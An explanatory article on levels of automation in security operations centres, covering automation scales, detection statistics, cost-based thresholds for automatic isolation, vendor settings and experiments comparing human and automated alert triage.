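# Levels of automation in security monitoring: analyst comfort, performance and trust

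## What is a level of automation in security monitoring?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Its software raises far more alerts than people can examine carefully, so most SOCs automate part of the work. The level of automation is how much of a task a tool does without a person. The same tool can have different levels for different tasks. For example, a SOC might let a tool delete known spam unsupervised, but only let it give advice on alerts about the payroll server.

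### One alert, from detection to response

Suppose a computer in an accounts department starts writing very large amounts of data to its disk late one evening. The cause could be ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for them, or a program compressing a dataset for the archive. *The Effect of Varying Levels of Automation During Initial Triage* (Cassenti, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses the compression example to explain why simple detection rules misfire.

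SOCs automate detection more readily than any other step because nobody could read the raw traffic. An intrusion detection system raises an alert when activity matches the signature of a known attack or departs from a record of normal behaviour, but it can do nothing more. Emge (2013), in *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense*, contrasts it with an intrusion prevention system, which detects in the same way but can also change the network to block the attack, for instance through a firewall. A SOC that buys only one of them has chosen a level of automation for part of its work.

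The next step is alert triage, the first sorting of alerts into likely attacks and false alarms. Junior (tier 1) analysts usually do it, and pass whatever they cannot explain to more experienced colleagues in tiers 2 and 3. For the accounts computer, an analyst might look up which program is writing to the disk and whether anyone scheduled an archive job for that evening. Tools can do some of this sorting before an analyst sees anything, by classifying alerts, ranking them, or grouping those that seem to belong together. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper about writing better detection rules, repeats a complaint that such tools come at the end of the process and do not reduce the large number of alerts generated.

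If the alert isn't dismissed during triage, somebody investigates what else the computer has done, whether other machines show the same pattern, and which parts of the business depend on that computer. An analyst can gather this evidence by hand, querying one log after another, or a tool can collect it. *Humans and Automation*, a review of research on automation in SOCs, describes tools that connect alerts from different products, add facts about the affected equipment, and show similar earlier incidents alongside the case.

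Mistakes begin to cause harm outside the SOC at the response stage. The usual actions are to disconnect the computer from the network, disable an account, restore files, or close the alert as harmless. A tool may recommend one of these actions or carry it out. Disconnecting the accounts computer at night because of an archive job is a nuisance, but wrongly disconnecting a payment server at midday could stop the business.

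### From manual work to full automation

Engineers long treated automation as a yes-or-no choice, giving each task either to the person or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) instead describes intermediate levels, which keep the operator involved enough to know what is going on. Sheridan and Verplank had already proposed a ten-level scale for remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the next three levels, the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts on its own, and the levels differ only in when it informs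 the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether.

Ten levels are too many to compare in most experiments. Cassenti and colleagues applied a five-level version, taken from Endsley and Kaber, to alert triage. The table illustrates each level using the accounts computer.

| Level of automation | Who does what | The accounts computer |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The analyst works without help from the tool | The analyst reads the alert, examines the computer and decides |
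| Decision support | The tool recommends; the analyst decides and acts | The tool labels the alert "probable ransomware" and suggests isolation; the analyst isolates the computer or closes the alert |
| Action with approval | The tool acts only after the analyst agrees | The tool prepares the isolation and waits for a click |
| Action with veto | The tool acts unless the analyst stops it | The tool announces that it will isolate the computer in two minutes; the analyst can cancel |
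| Full automation | The tool decides and acts with no person involved | The tool isolates the computer, and the analyst may read about it later in a log |

Cassenti and colleagues call action with approval "consensual AI" and action with veto "monitored AI". At both levels the tool proposes an action and the analyst can refuse it, but they differ in what happens when she doesn't respond. If the tool proposes disconnecting a computer while she is on the phone or busy with other alerts, the computer stays connected under action with approval and goes offline under action with veto.

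Referring to levels by name is safer than using numbers, because researchers number them in incompatible ways. Sheridan and Verplank use "level 5" for action with approval, while Cassenti and colleagues use it for full automation. Emge's experiment runs the scale in the opposite direction, from level 1, where software resolves every alert, to level 8, where the administrator resolves all of them. His scale is also of a different kind, since level 5 is a severity threshold that sends roughly three quarters of the alerts to the software and leaves the less serious quarter to the person.

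### Four stages of a task

A single scale also can't show that a tool does a great deal of one part of a job and nothing of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

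A single level of automation cannot usefully describe a tool whose stages are automated to different degrees. A fairly ordinary SOC tool, for example, collects logs from every computer with no human involvement, so the first stage is fully automated. It also does most of the analysis by scoring how likely each alert is to be malicious, though an analyst can overrule the score. It does not recommend a response, so the analyst chooses the action. Once the analyst decides to isolate a computer, the tool sends the necessary commands to the network equipment.

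The stages also let experimenters build aids that differ in a controlled way. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group's aid only diagnosed faults. Another group's aid also listed suitable repairs, which the students had to carry out themselves, and a further group's aid made the repairs too, once the student had confirmed the plan. Manzey and colleagues describe the aids as differing in *degree* of automation, a term that covers both a higher level within a stage and the inclusion of later stages. The meaning of "degree" also varies between fields. In *Humans and Automation*, it means the number of SOC processes that a team has automated, while "level" means how far each one is automated.

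Levels of automation are easy to confuse with stages. Drawing on earlier research, Cassenti and colleagues suggest that the drawbacks of automation start to grow when a tool moves from processing information to selecting actions, and they place that point between action with approval and action with veto. But a tool at the level of decision support has already selected an action when it recommends isolating a computer. Their mapping may hold for their own task, in which the tool only sorted alerts into real and false, but it would not hold for the response step of a working SOC.

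Some researchers think the scales do more harm than good. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, records their objections that the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of labour, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that "semi-autonomous" has no definite meaning without a scale, and that a scale does not require the level to stay fixed. The defenders seem right on the second point at least, since a tool can move between the levels a scale describes.

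Adjustable autonomy, which the National Academies call flexible autonomy, is any arrangement that lets the level of automation change during use. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level. For example, the tool might switch from action with approval to action with veto whenever more than two hundred alerts are waiting. In adaptable automation, a person changes the level, as when a shift leader makes the same switch from a settings page because half the team is ill. An arrangement can also mix the two, with the system proposing a change and a person confirming it.

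### What the studies measure

The best level of automation may differ depending on whether researchers are asking about performance, trust, reliance or comfort. Performance is how well the person and tool do the job together, measured by how many attacks they catch, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. Trust is an attitude, the person's willingness to depend on the tool. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, as Cassenti and colleagues did at the end of each session.

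Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often people accept the tool's output or leave it unchecked. Manzey and colleagues could observe it directly because the readings a student needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for only ten seconds. A student who accepted the diagnosis without clicking had relied on the aid, regardless of any answers on a questionnaire. Researchers use the term automation bias when people follow a tool despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any.

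Comfort is how acceptable people find working at a given level, and studies measure it through stated preference, satisfaction or worry. An analyst can be comfortable with full automation because it removes the dullest part of her shift, and never learn how many attacks it missed. Another may distrust a tool and still accept nearly everything it recommends because the queue is long. So a survey of 720 analysts that finds little liking for the intermediate levels does not strictly contradict a small experiment that finds some advantage in them, because the two concern different things.

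### Hits, false alarms and rare attacks

Performance needs more than one number, and an example shows why. Cassenti and colleagues gave their participants a simulated tool that marked each alert as a real threat or a false alarm. In the condition where 5% of alerts were real, it marked 85% of the real ones correctly and wrongly marked 20.7% of the harmless ones as threats. Applied to 2,000 alerts, those rates give these counts:

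| | Tool marks as attack | Tool marks as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Harmless | 393 | 1,507 | 1,900 |
| Total | 478 | 1,522 | 2,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the tool flags, 85 out of 100. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts that it flags, 393 out of 1,900. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the tool is right about 80% of the time, while an analyst who called every alert harmless would be right 95% of the time but miss every attack.

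Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, separates two things that the hit rate mixes up. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well someone can tell attacks from harmless events. Response bias is how ready they are to call something an attack when in doubt. Both come from the same two rates, after a function z has converted each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve:

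d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the tool, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.207) is −0.82, so d′ is about 1.85 and the bias is about −0.11. A d′ of zero would mean that the tool flagged harmless alerts as often as real attacks. The negative bias means that it leans slightly toward flagging alerts as attacks; a positive bias would mean the opposite.

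An analyst with the same sensitivity as the tool but a bias of +1 would catch only 47 of the 100 attacks, and raise 51 false alarms instead of 393. She is as good as the tool at telling the two kinds of alert apart, but she requires more evidence before calling something an attack. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Cassenti and colleagues awarded or deducted ten points for each real threat and one point for each harmless alert, which would give the tool 1,814 points and the analyst 1,738. If a missed attack counted fifty times as much as a false alarm, which may be closer to the truth for an intruder who then goes unnoticed for months, the tool would score much higher than the analyst.

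The table shows another awkward fact. Of the 478 alerts that the tool flags, only 85 are real attacks, or 18%. Much of the trouble comes from the rarity of attacks and not from the quality of the tool, as a far better detector makes plain. Suppose that it watches a million events a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, and that it has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 99 of the attack events. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. An analyst who opens one of its alerts has about a 1% chance of finding an attack. In general, with p for the share of events that are attacks:

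share of alerts that are real = (hit rate × p) ÷ [hit rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)]

Improving the hit rate hardly helps, because even a perfect one would add only one real alert to the day's 10,098. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. The base-rate fallacy here is judging an alert by the detector's quality while forgetting how rare attacks are.

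The arithmetic is harder in real SOCs because "harmless" covers several kinds of event. The 21 practitioners Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed for *99% False Positives* attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly report an event with a legitimate explanation. The archive job on the accounts computer is an example, since the rule looked for heavy disk writing and the job did write heavily to disk. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts of a working SOC and added a category for attempted attacks. A failed attempt is hostile in intent but harmless in effect, so one study may count an alert about it as a hit and another may count it as a false alarm.

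## How can a security tool's level of automation be adjusted?

SOCs vary a tool's level of automation by task, machine or time, because a tool that acted on every alert would keep disconnecting healthy computers and one that always waited for a person would let some attacks continue overnight. An administrator, an analyst, the vendor or the tool itself may change the level, and any of the signals they respond to can be misleading.

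### Fixing the level by type of task

In the simplest arrangement, an administrator decides in advance which tasks the tool may do alone, based only on the category of the alert. The vendor D3 Security offers four modes for each class of alert, from fully deterministic to fully autonomous, and also sets approval requirements according to how risky each command is. In every mode, its tool investigates automatically and only the response waits for a person.

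Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's software for protecting computers, lets an administrator choose among five automation settings for each group of devices. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, the tool deals with anything it classifies as malicious under full automation, and doesn't investigate at all on the lowest setting. The three settings in between require approval for every file, for files outside temporary folders, or only for files in core folders such as the Windows directory. The folder presumably matters because a mistake in a temporary folder rarely breaks anything, whereas removing part of the operating system can stop a computer from working.

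Categories like these are crude, since a file's folder is a poor guide to what the file does. They also stay in use after the reasons for them no longer apply. Microsoft made full automation the default for customers who joined from 16 August 2020, but kept approval for all folders as the default for earlier customers. Two companies with the same product may therefore run it at quite different levels because one bought it a month earlier.

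### A threshold on the tool's confidence

A tool can also change its level of automation from one alert to the next, acting alone when its confidence is high enough and otherwise requesting an analyst's input. Someone still has to choose the confidence threshold, which they can do with a short calculation.

Suppose that a tool estimates a probability p that a computer is under attack. It can isolate the computer now, or leave it connected until an analyst has looked. If the activity is harmless, isolating was a mistake, with cost F. If the attack is real, waiting was a mistake, and the extra damage done in the meantime costs D. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the mistake multiplied by the chance of making it:

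isolate now: (1 − p) × F

wait for a person: p × D

Isolating is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pD. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + D), so the tool should isolate the computer automatically when

p > F ÷ (F + D)

In this invented example, F is 1 for wrongly isolating an employee's laptop, which wastes about an hour of one person's work. D is 20 because waiting during a real attack gives the intruder time to reach other machines. The threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Wrongly isolating a hospital server that wards use to look up patients' records is far more serious. If F is 30 and D is still 20, the threshold is 30/50, or 0.6. If an alert had a 0.3 probability of being a real attack, the tool would isolate the laptop at once but leave the server running until an analyst had looked at the alert.

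Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a more general version for LookOut, a program that guessed whether someone reading an email wanted to make an appointment. He assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't) and solved for the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected value. F is how much worse acting is than not acting when the user doesn't want the program to act, and D is how much better it is when the user does. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that it can be right to act as if something improbable were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

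The laptop is an example of this. The rule isolates it at a probability of 0.06, although 94 of every 100 such isolations would be mistakes. A team that finds this intolerable has probably set F too low, because each needless isolation tries its colleagues' patience as well as taking an hour of their work.

Vendors may choose the threshold themselves. Defender's automatic attack disruption contains computers and accounts while an attack is in progress, and Microsoft maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for those actions. It defines confidence as the detector's precision, the share of its detections that are real attacks. As a threshold for a single alert, 0.99 would be right only if a needless containment did 99 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, which seems unlikely for most laptops. But Microsoft acts on many networks without knowing how much harm either mistake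 would do on each, so its caution is understandable. Precision could also be much lower on an unusual network, even if it averages 99% across all customers.

### Scores that do not match reality

The rule works only if the tool's scores match real frequencies, so that about 60 of every 100 alerts scored 0.6 are real attacks. Often they don't. Developers commonly train a detector on a dataset with a far higher proportion of attacks than a real network has. Elkan shows how to correct for the difference, provided that attacks and harmless events each look the same in the training data and the real network. Suppose half the training examples were attacks, but only 5% of the alerts in the SOC are. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. In the SOC those odds shrink by a factor of 19, to 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. A tool that used the uncorrected 0.9 would isolate the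 hospital server when it should have requested an analyst's approval.

Some detectors also give scores too close to 0 or 1 when the evidence is only moderate. Elkan notes that the naive Bayesian classifier, a common type, still tends to rank cases in the right order, and he recommends finding a threshold by experiment instead of trusting the formula. This is good advice for a bank with thousands of confirmed frauds, but a SOC that confirms a dozen serious attacks a year will struggle to tell whether a score of 0.6 really means a probability of 0.3.

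An attacker can also produce the signal on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an experiment by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the security training organisation SANS Institute. He built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder working through several of them. Once Defender's confidence passed its threshold, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and made the network's central account system inaccessible. Microsoft did not comment on his paper.

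A laboratory with 18 accounts is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a company, but it does reveal a gap in the threshold rule, which is applied to each isolation separately. Disabling the last working administrator account does far more harm than disabling the first, so F should rise with each action the tool takes. Limiting the number of automatic actions per hour would roughly account for this.

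### The value of the machine and whether the action can be undone

Many teams simply tell the tool to be more careful with important machines, without estimating costs. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, scores machines by importance, giving a firewall 5 points, a mail or web server 4, a Unix workstation 2 and a Windows computer 1. The damage cost is the machine's points multiplied by a base figure for the type of attack. An attack that knocks out a service has a base of 30, so its damage cost is 150 against a firewall and 60 against a Unix workstation. The system responds only if the damage cost is at least as high as the cost of responding. Simple probing of a network has a base damage of 2 and a base response cost of 5, so the system just logs it.

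Lee and colleagues suggest multiplying the response cost by the same points, but importance then cancels out and the firewall gets the same decision as the office computer. Doubling both F and D also leaves the threshold rule's result unchanged. Extra caution makes sense only where importance increases the harm from a wrong isolation more than the harm from an attack, which is plausible for the hospital server. For a backup server, importance increases the harm from an attack more, because nobody would miss the server for an hour but its loss could make recovery impossible. The tool should therefore act more quickly on a backup server than on a laptop.

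A team needs only the ratio of the two costs. Lee and colleagues warn that trying to put an exact figure on everything usually misleads, and recommend comparing rough magnitudes. They also count an easily forgotten cost, since blocking a legitimate user can do the same damage as an attack that takes the service down.

If a person can quickly undo an action, F is smaller and the tool can act on weaker evidence. *Governing Autonomous Response*, from the security company Vijilan, advises teams to automate the narrowest and most reversible actions first, such as isolating a computer or suspending a session. Microsoft puts a time limit on automatic device isolation, lets operators release a device early, and provides a way to undo every automatic containment. Another vendor, Darktrace, offers graded responses that range from blocking one kind of connection, to restricting a device to its normal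 behaviour, to quarantining it entirely.

People can undo a tool's action only if they realise that the tool took it. CSO Online, citing Enriquez's paper, also reports an incident in spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts mistook the restrictions for an attack spreading through the company and called in the security leadership before they found the cause.

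Administrators can also exempt users, devices and network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because an intruder on an exempt machine has more time to work. For device groups, the setting that exempts them also controls automated investigation, so an administrator who chooses "no automated response" to protect a payment server from needless isolation also stops Defender from automatically investigating malware on it.

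### Approval queues and timed vetoes

Asking a person also takes analyst time. Horvitz treats asking as a third option beside acting and doing nothing, which produces two thresholds. The tool does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one. In the invented example, suppose that each question adds a loss of 0.2 in analyst time and that ignoring a real attack altogether causes a loss of 100. Asking is better than ignoring when p is above 0.2 ÷ (100 − 20), or 0.0025. Acting is better than asking when p is above (F − 0.2) ÷ (F + D), which is about 0.04 for the laptop and still about 0.6 for the server. The tool therefore sends an analyst nearly every server alert that it doesn't ignore.

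In Defender for Endpoint, a pending action expires after seven days if no one responds, and Microsoft treats it as rejected. An unread request therefore has the same result as a decision to leave the file alone. The delay can also leave an incident half resolved. In a reply to a user on a Microsoft forum, ckyalo (2026) explained that Defender may complete some actions while others still await approval.

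Darktrace calls action with approval Human Confirmation Mode. In one attack it describes, its tool was in this mode and recommended blocking a suspicious download but could not act without approval, so the download went ahead and the infected device contacted the attacker's server again. Darktrace says the tool would have stopped the attack there if allowed to act. That is probably true in this case, but a vendor has little reason to publicise cases where a person rejected a bad recommendation.

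The countdown for a timed veto should be shorter when an attack is likely and delay would be harmful. Horvitz made LookOut's waiting time depend on its estimate of what the user wanted. Unlike a timed veto, though, LookOut treated silence as a no, and it apologised and disappeared. If nobody is at the desk in a SOC overnight, action with veto is full automation with a short delay.

### Triggers based on analyst workload

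Waiting does more harm the longer it lasts. If analysts normally open an alert about the hospital server within ten minutes, D might be 20. When many alerts arrive and the wait grows to an hour, D might be 120, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 30/150, or 0.2. This is a reason to let the system raise its own level of automation when the queue is long, based on the number of unread alerts or the age of the oldest one.

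Busy analysts are also slower to notice and reverse a mistake, which weakens the argument. If a wrongly isolated server stays offline six times as long, F rises from 30 to 180, and the threshold returns to 180/300, or 0.6. Similarly, Horvitz points out that a LookOut user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold, while a user absorbed in another task loses more from an unwanted interruption, which raises it. A workload trigger therefore makes most sense for actions that expire automatically, such as a time-limited isolation.

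Lee and colleagues observe that an overloaded response team may have to raise its own thresholds, and then it ignores real attacks. They also describe attackers who flood a detection system with hostile traffic so that it misses the intrusion that matters. Attackers could manipulate a workload trigger in the same way, since anyone who can create alerts can lengthen the queue. Even without an attacker, a trigger set at two hundred alerts could switch the automation level back and forth as the queue rises and falls around that number, leaving analysts unsure whether the tool is waiting for them.

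### Switching by hand

A person can change the level of automation for any reason, including a hunch. Darktrace lets customers restrict automatic action to certain times, devices or events, so a SOC could require confirmation during the day and let the tool act alone at night. The company says many customers start in Human Confirmation Mode and switch to fully autonomous operation within weeks. In an article Darktrace published, one of these customers, AAA Washington, said it started in that mode because it was risk-averse.

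A few weeks of good recommendations mostly show how the tool handles harmless activity, because there may have been no serious attack in that time. Vijilan advises customers to compare the tool's decisions with real outcomes before increasing its autonomy, and regards the increase as a risk for executives to accept.

The person who notices a problem may not have permission to change the level of automation. In Defender, only a security administrator or someone more senior can edit the exemptions from attack disruption, and a customer who wants to opt out of the feature has to open a support case with Microsoft. This prevents an intruder who has stolen a junior analyst's account from switching off the defences, but also prevents a junior analyst on the night shift from doing so when the defences are causing the problem. People also forget to reverse temporary changes.

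Sometimes the vendor changes the level. In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft employee israelcohen (2021) announced that customers who had opted into public previews would switch by default from approving every remediation to full automation. Microsoft now recommends full automation to everyone, and reports that customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers at lower levels. This figure is weak evidence because customers chose their own levels, a tool that doesn't require approval will remove more, and the comparison leaves out harmless files removed by mistake.

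### Vendors' maturity scales

Some vendors define levels of automation for a whole SOC to move through. SentinelOne's *The Impact of AI in Accelerating Autonomous Security Operations* adapts the six levels that the engineering body SAE defined for self-driving cars, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The most useful idea it borrows is the "request to intervene". At Level 3, the system handles whole investigations under defined conditions and hands over to an analyst when it meets something it can't handle. The tool lowers its own level when it detects an unfamiliar case, so an attack that looks routine would never trigger the request. SentinelOne warns that newer analysts who have never mastered the basics may be unable to take over in a crisis.

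A higher level of automation is not necessarily better. The same SOC can reasonably let a tool act alone on laptops but require it to ask before acting on servers. SentinelOne accepts that the right level varies between organisations. In *Where Should Humans Sit in AI-Driven Cybersecurity?*, written for the vendor Exabeam, Whitelaw (2026) acknowledges that approving every action adds delay where speed matters. But she describes the fully autonomous SOC as a boundary rather than a goal, because the signals are incomplete and attackers adapt. She prefers "human on the loop", in which the tool acts within set limits while people watch and can step in.

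### A formula for autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, also start from the driving scale, but try to calculate how much autonomy a task should get. They define autonomy, A, as a number from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust in the tool, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement, H, is whatever is left, 1 − A. The value of A then corresponds to one of five levels:

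| Level | Range of A | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | Manual control |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Decision support |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Action with approval, at least for critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | The tool acts alone on defined tasks; analysts supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Full automation, with occasional audits |

Suppose both weights are 0.5. Blocking a network address widely known to be malicious is simple and safe, so C and R might be 0.2 and T might be 0.9. Then A = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, which is Level 4. Investigating a previously unknown exploit on the hospital server is hard and risky, so C and R might be 0.9 and T might be 0.2. Then A = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is Level 1. Both results fall within the ranges that Mohsin and colleagues suggest for such tasks.

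The formula works less well at the extremes. If T is 1, the second bracket is zero and A is 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted tool may do anything to the hospital server without asking. The threshold rule keeps a higher threshold for the server however good the tool is. If T is 0, a tool that nobody trusts still gets an A of 0.8 on the easy task, enough to act alone. If T is 0, both weights are 1 and the task is as complex and risky as possible, A is −1, which has no meaning. The ranges also have gaps, so a result of 0.1, 0.65 or 0.85 doesn't belong to any level.

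Mohsin and colleagues calculate trust as a weighted average of the tool's explainability, past performance and certainty, which is not quite the same as the trust analysts feel. With equal weights, a tool with perfect scores for explainability and certainty but only 0.4 for past performance gets a trust value of 0.8. Overconfidence raises the trust value, even though it makes the threshold rule unreliable.

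A deeper problem is that R is a single number, so it doesn't separate the risk of acting wrongly from the risk of waiting. The case for automatic isolation depends on comparing the two. Waiting is risky during a fast-moving attack on a backup server, yet the formula reduces autonomy because it counts the situation as high-risk. The formula also omits workload, although Mohsin and colleagues write that control should shift toward the AI as analysts get busier.

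Mohsin and colleagues' case study used CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models, in exercises on a simulated port. Attackers tried to falsify readings from water-depth sensors, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfere with a driverless train. CyberAlly worked mostly at Level 2. The researchers report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts checked everything at first and gave the assistant more freedom as it proved accurate. They also had to reverse some blocks it had imposed by mistake.

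The exercises are decent evidence that a language-model assistant can speed up a SOC in a simulation, and that people will gradually loosen their control of it. They don't test the formula, because Mohsin and colleagues report no values of C, R, T or the weights for any decision in the exercises. The analysts seem to have adjusted the level by judgement. The gains also don't show that one level is better than another, because the assistant's level changed during the exercises and no group used the same assistant at a fixed level for comparison.

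## Do people catch more attacks with partial or with full automation?

To compare levels of automation fairly, researchers have to give similar people the same tool at different fixed levels and count what they catch. Few have done this for security monitoring. In the experiment that covered the most levels, full automation caught the most attacks but also raised the most false alarms, so the best level depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The experiments described first are from 2013 to 2022 and used far weaker tools than those a SOC can buy in 2026, so they are better evidence of how people use a tool's advice than of how good that advice is now.

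### Four levels on a test network

Emge asked network administrators to defend a virtual network of four workstations and six servers against staged attacks. After ten minutes' training, each was to spend 20 minutes at each of four levels of automation, in random order. Each session had four waves of 7 to 25 attacks, with at most ten seconds between attacks. Depending on the level, an expert system handled all the alerts, only the more serious ones, or none. This program looked up a set response to each kind of attack.

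Emge planned for 19 administrators and assigned them at random to a desktop or a mobile interface. His thesis doesn't give the number who finished or the number who used each interface. Desktop users had to combine information from several windows. The mobile app showed the network on one screen and recommended a response to every alert it left to the administrator. The table gives the average share of alerts resolved.

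| Who handles the alerts | Mobile | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Software handles all of them (full automation) | 99.3% | 94.4% |
| Software handles about three quarters | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Software handles fewer than 1% | 68.5% | 22.2% |
| Administrator handles all of them | 67.0% | 19.8% |

The mobile figure for full automation leaves out one administrator who didn't notice that the software had failed, so it flatters that level.

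Emge compared the levels in pairs with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of results tends to be higher than another. He found no significant difference between full automation and the three-quarters setting on the mobile interface (p = 0.38), but full automation did better on the desktop (p = 0.03). Both settings did better than the two mostly manual ones on both interfaces. The test is meant for sets of results from different people, but Emge had everyone work at every level. He also made 12 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and several of the differences would no longer be significant after a correction.

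He recommended the three-quarters setting for the mobile interface because it resolved about as many alerts as full automation while keeping administrators involved. He measured involvement by counting extra actions, meaning those that no alert required. Desktop users took 3 under full automation, 30 at the three-quarters setting, and 14 and 12 at the two mostly manual settings. A single administrator took 36 of those 59 actions, so the counts are weak evidence for sharing the work. On the mobile interface, one person took all 21 extra actions under full automation, and there were only 3 at the three-quarters setting.

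The expert system was almost certain to do better, because Emge wrote its table of responses for the same attacks he staged, which left little for human judgement to add. He measured how many alerts people could process before they fell behind, which was between 75 and 100 on the mobile interface and fewer than 50 on the desktop. Given the desktop figure of 73.8%, the administrators must have resolved very few of the alerts left to them if the software dealt with most of the three quarters assigned to it. The administrators' alerts were the least serious, such as attempts to overfill a mailbox, so a real team might not have minded missing them.

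The bottom row of the table also compares levels of automation, though Emge didn't intend it to. The mobile app recommended a response to every alert, so its users had decision support, while desktop users had manual control. The mobile users resolved more than three times as many alerts. Some of that difference must come from the app's simpler layout, but the recommendations probably saved a lot of time too.

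### Three detectors and no difference

In *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation*, Cooke (2019) tested 172 psychology students and found that the level of automation had no effect. The students watched a log that showed a new entry every two or three seconds, and they had to mark each attack as a virus, a worm or a password-guessing attack before the next entry appeared. Of the 542 entries, 153 were attacks. A simulated detector listed its alerts beside the log.

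Each student used one of three detectors. The first imitated a tool that searches for known attacks and displayed only the name of the attack. The second imitated a tool that flags anything unusual and displayed only the suspicious log entry. The third displayed both. Cooke also set the detector to interpret 60%, 80% or 95% of entries correctly, which made nine groups of about 19 students. The students' ability to tell attacks from harmless entries did not differ significantly by type of detector (p = 0.36) or by reliability (p = 0.89).

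The students caught 39% of attacks with the 60% detector and 36% with the 95% one, although copying the better detector's alerts should have caught most of them. On average, they answered 5% of the questions about what was happening on the network correctly. Cooke suspects a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that everyone does badly and no aid makes a visible difference. The experiment was also too small to detect minor effects, so reliability may still matter.

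Cooke varied how much the detector analysed and displayed, but the student made every decision, so even a clear result would not have settled whether partial or full automation is better.

### Five levels of alert triage

Cassenti and colleagues varied how much of the decision-making was automated, across five levels from manual control to full automation. They recruited 78 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of these, 23 had unsuitable computers and 15 turned out to be bots, which left 40, or about eight per level. The groups probably differed in size, because the overall averages in the paper don't match what you get by averaging the five levels equally.

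Participants saw screens of 20 alerts and had 90 seconds per screen to sort the alerts into threats and false alarms. An alert was a threat if it contained any of 20 listed codes, five in each of four columns, and participants could write the codes down. Everyone did ten screens where an average of 5% of alerts were threats and ten where the average was 20%. After each screen they saw the right answers and their score, which rose or fell by ten points for each threat and one point for each harmless alert.

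The researchers set the tool to catch about 80% of threats and to flag about 20% of harmless alerts. Under full automation, participants saw the tool's results but could not respond, so the bottom row below shows only the tool's performance.

| Level | Hit rate, 5% threats | False alarm rate | d′ | Hit rate, 20% threats | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 45% | 1.7% | 2.00 | 49% | 0.9% | 2.35 |
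| Decision support | 43% | 1.2% | 2.10 | 64% | 5.8% | 1.94 |
| Action with approval | 51% | 3.3% | 1.87 | 67% | 6.0% | 1.99 |
| Action with veto | 56% | 12.8% | 1.29 | 59% | 10.1% | 1.50 |
| Full automation | 85% | 20.7% | 1.85 | 81% | 19.7% | 1.73 |

Full automation caught far more threats than any group of people, so the hit rates don't seem to support Cassenti and colleagues' conclusion that an intermediate level is best for this kind of work. Overall accuracy doesn't consistently support it either. When 5% of alerts were threats, decision support had the highest accuracy, but its 95.8% was barely better than the 95% for marking every alert harmless. When 20% were threats, manual control had the highest accuracy, at 89.1%.

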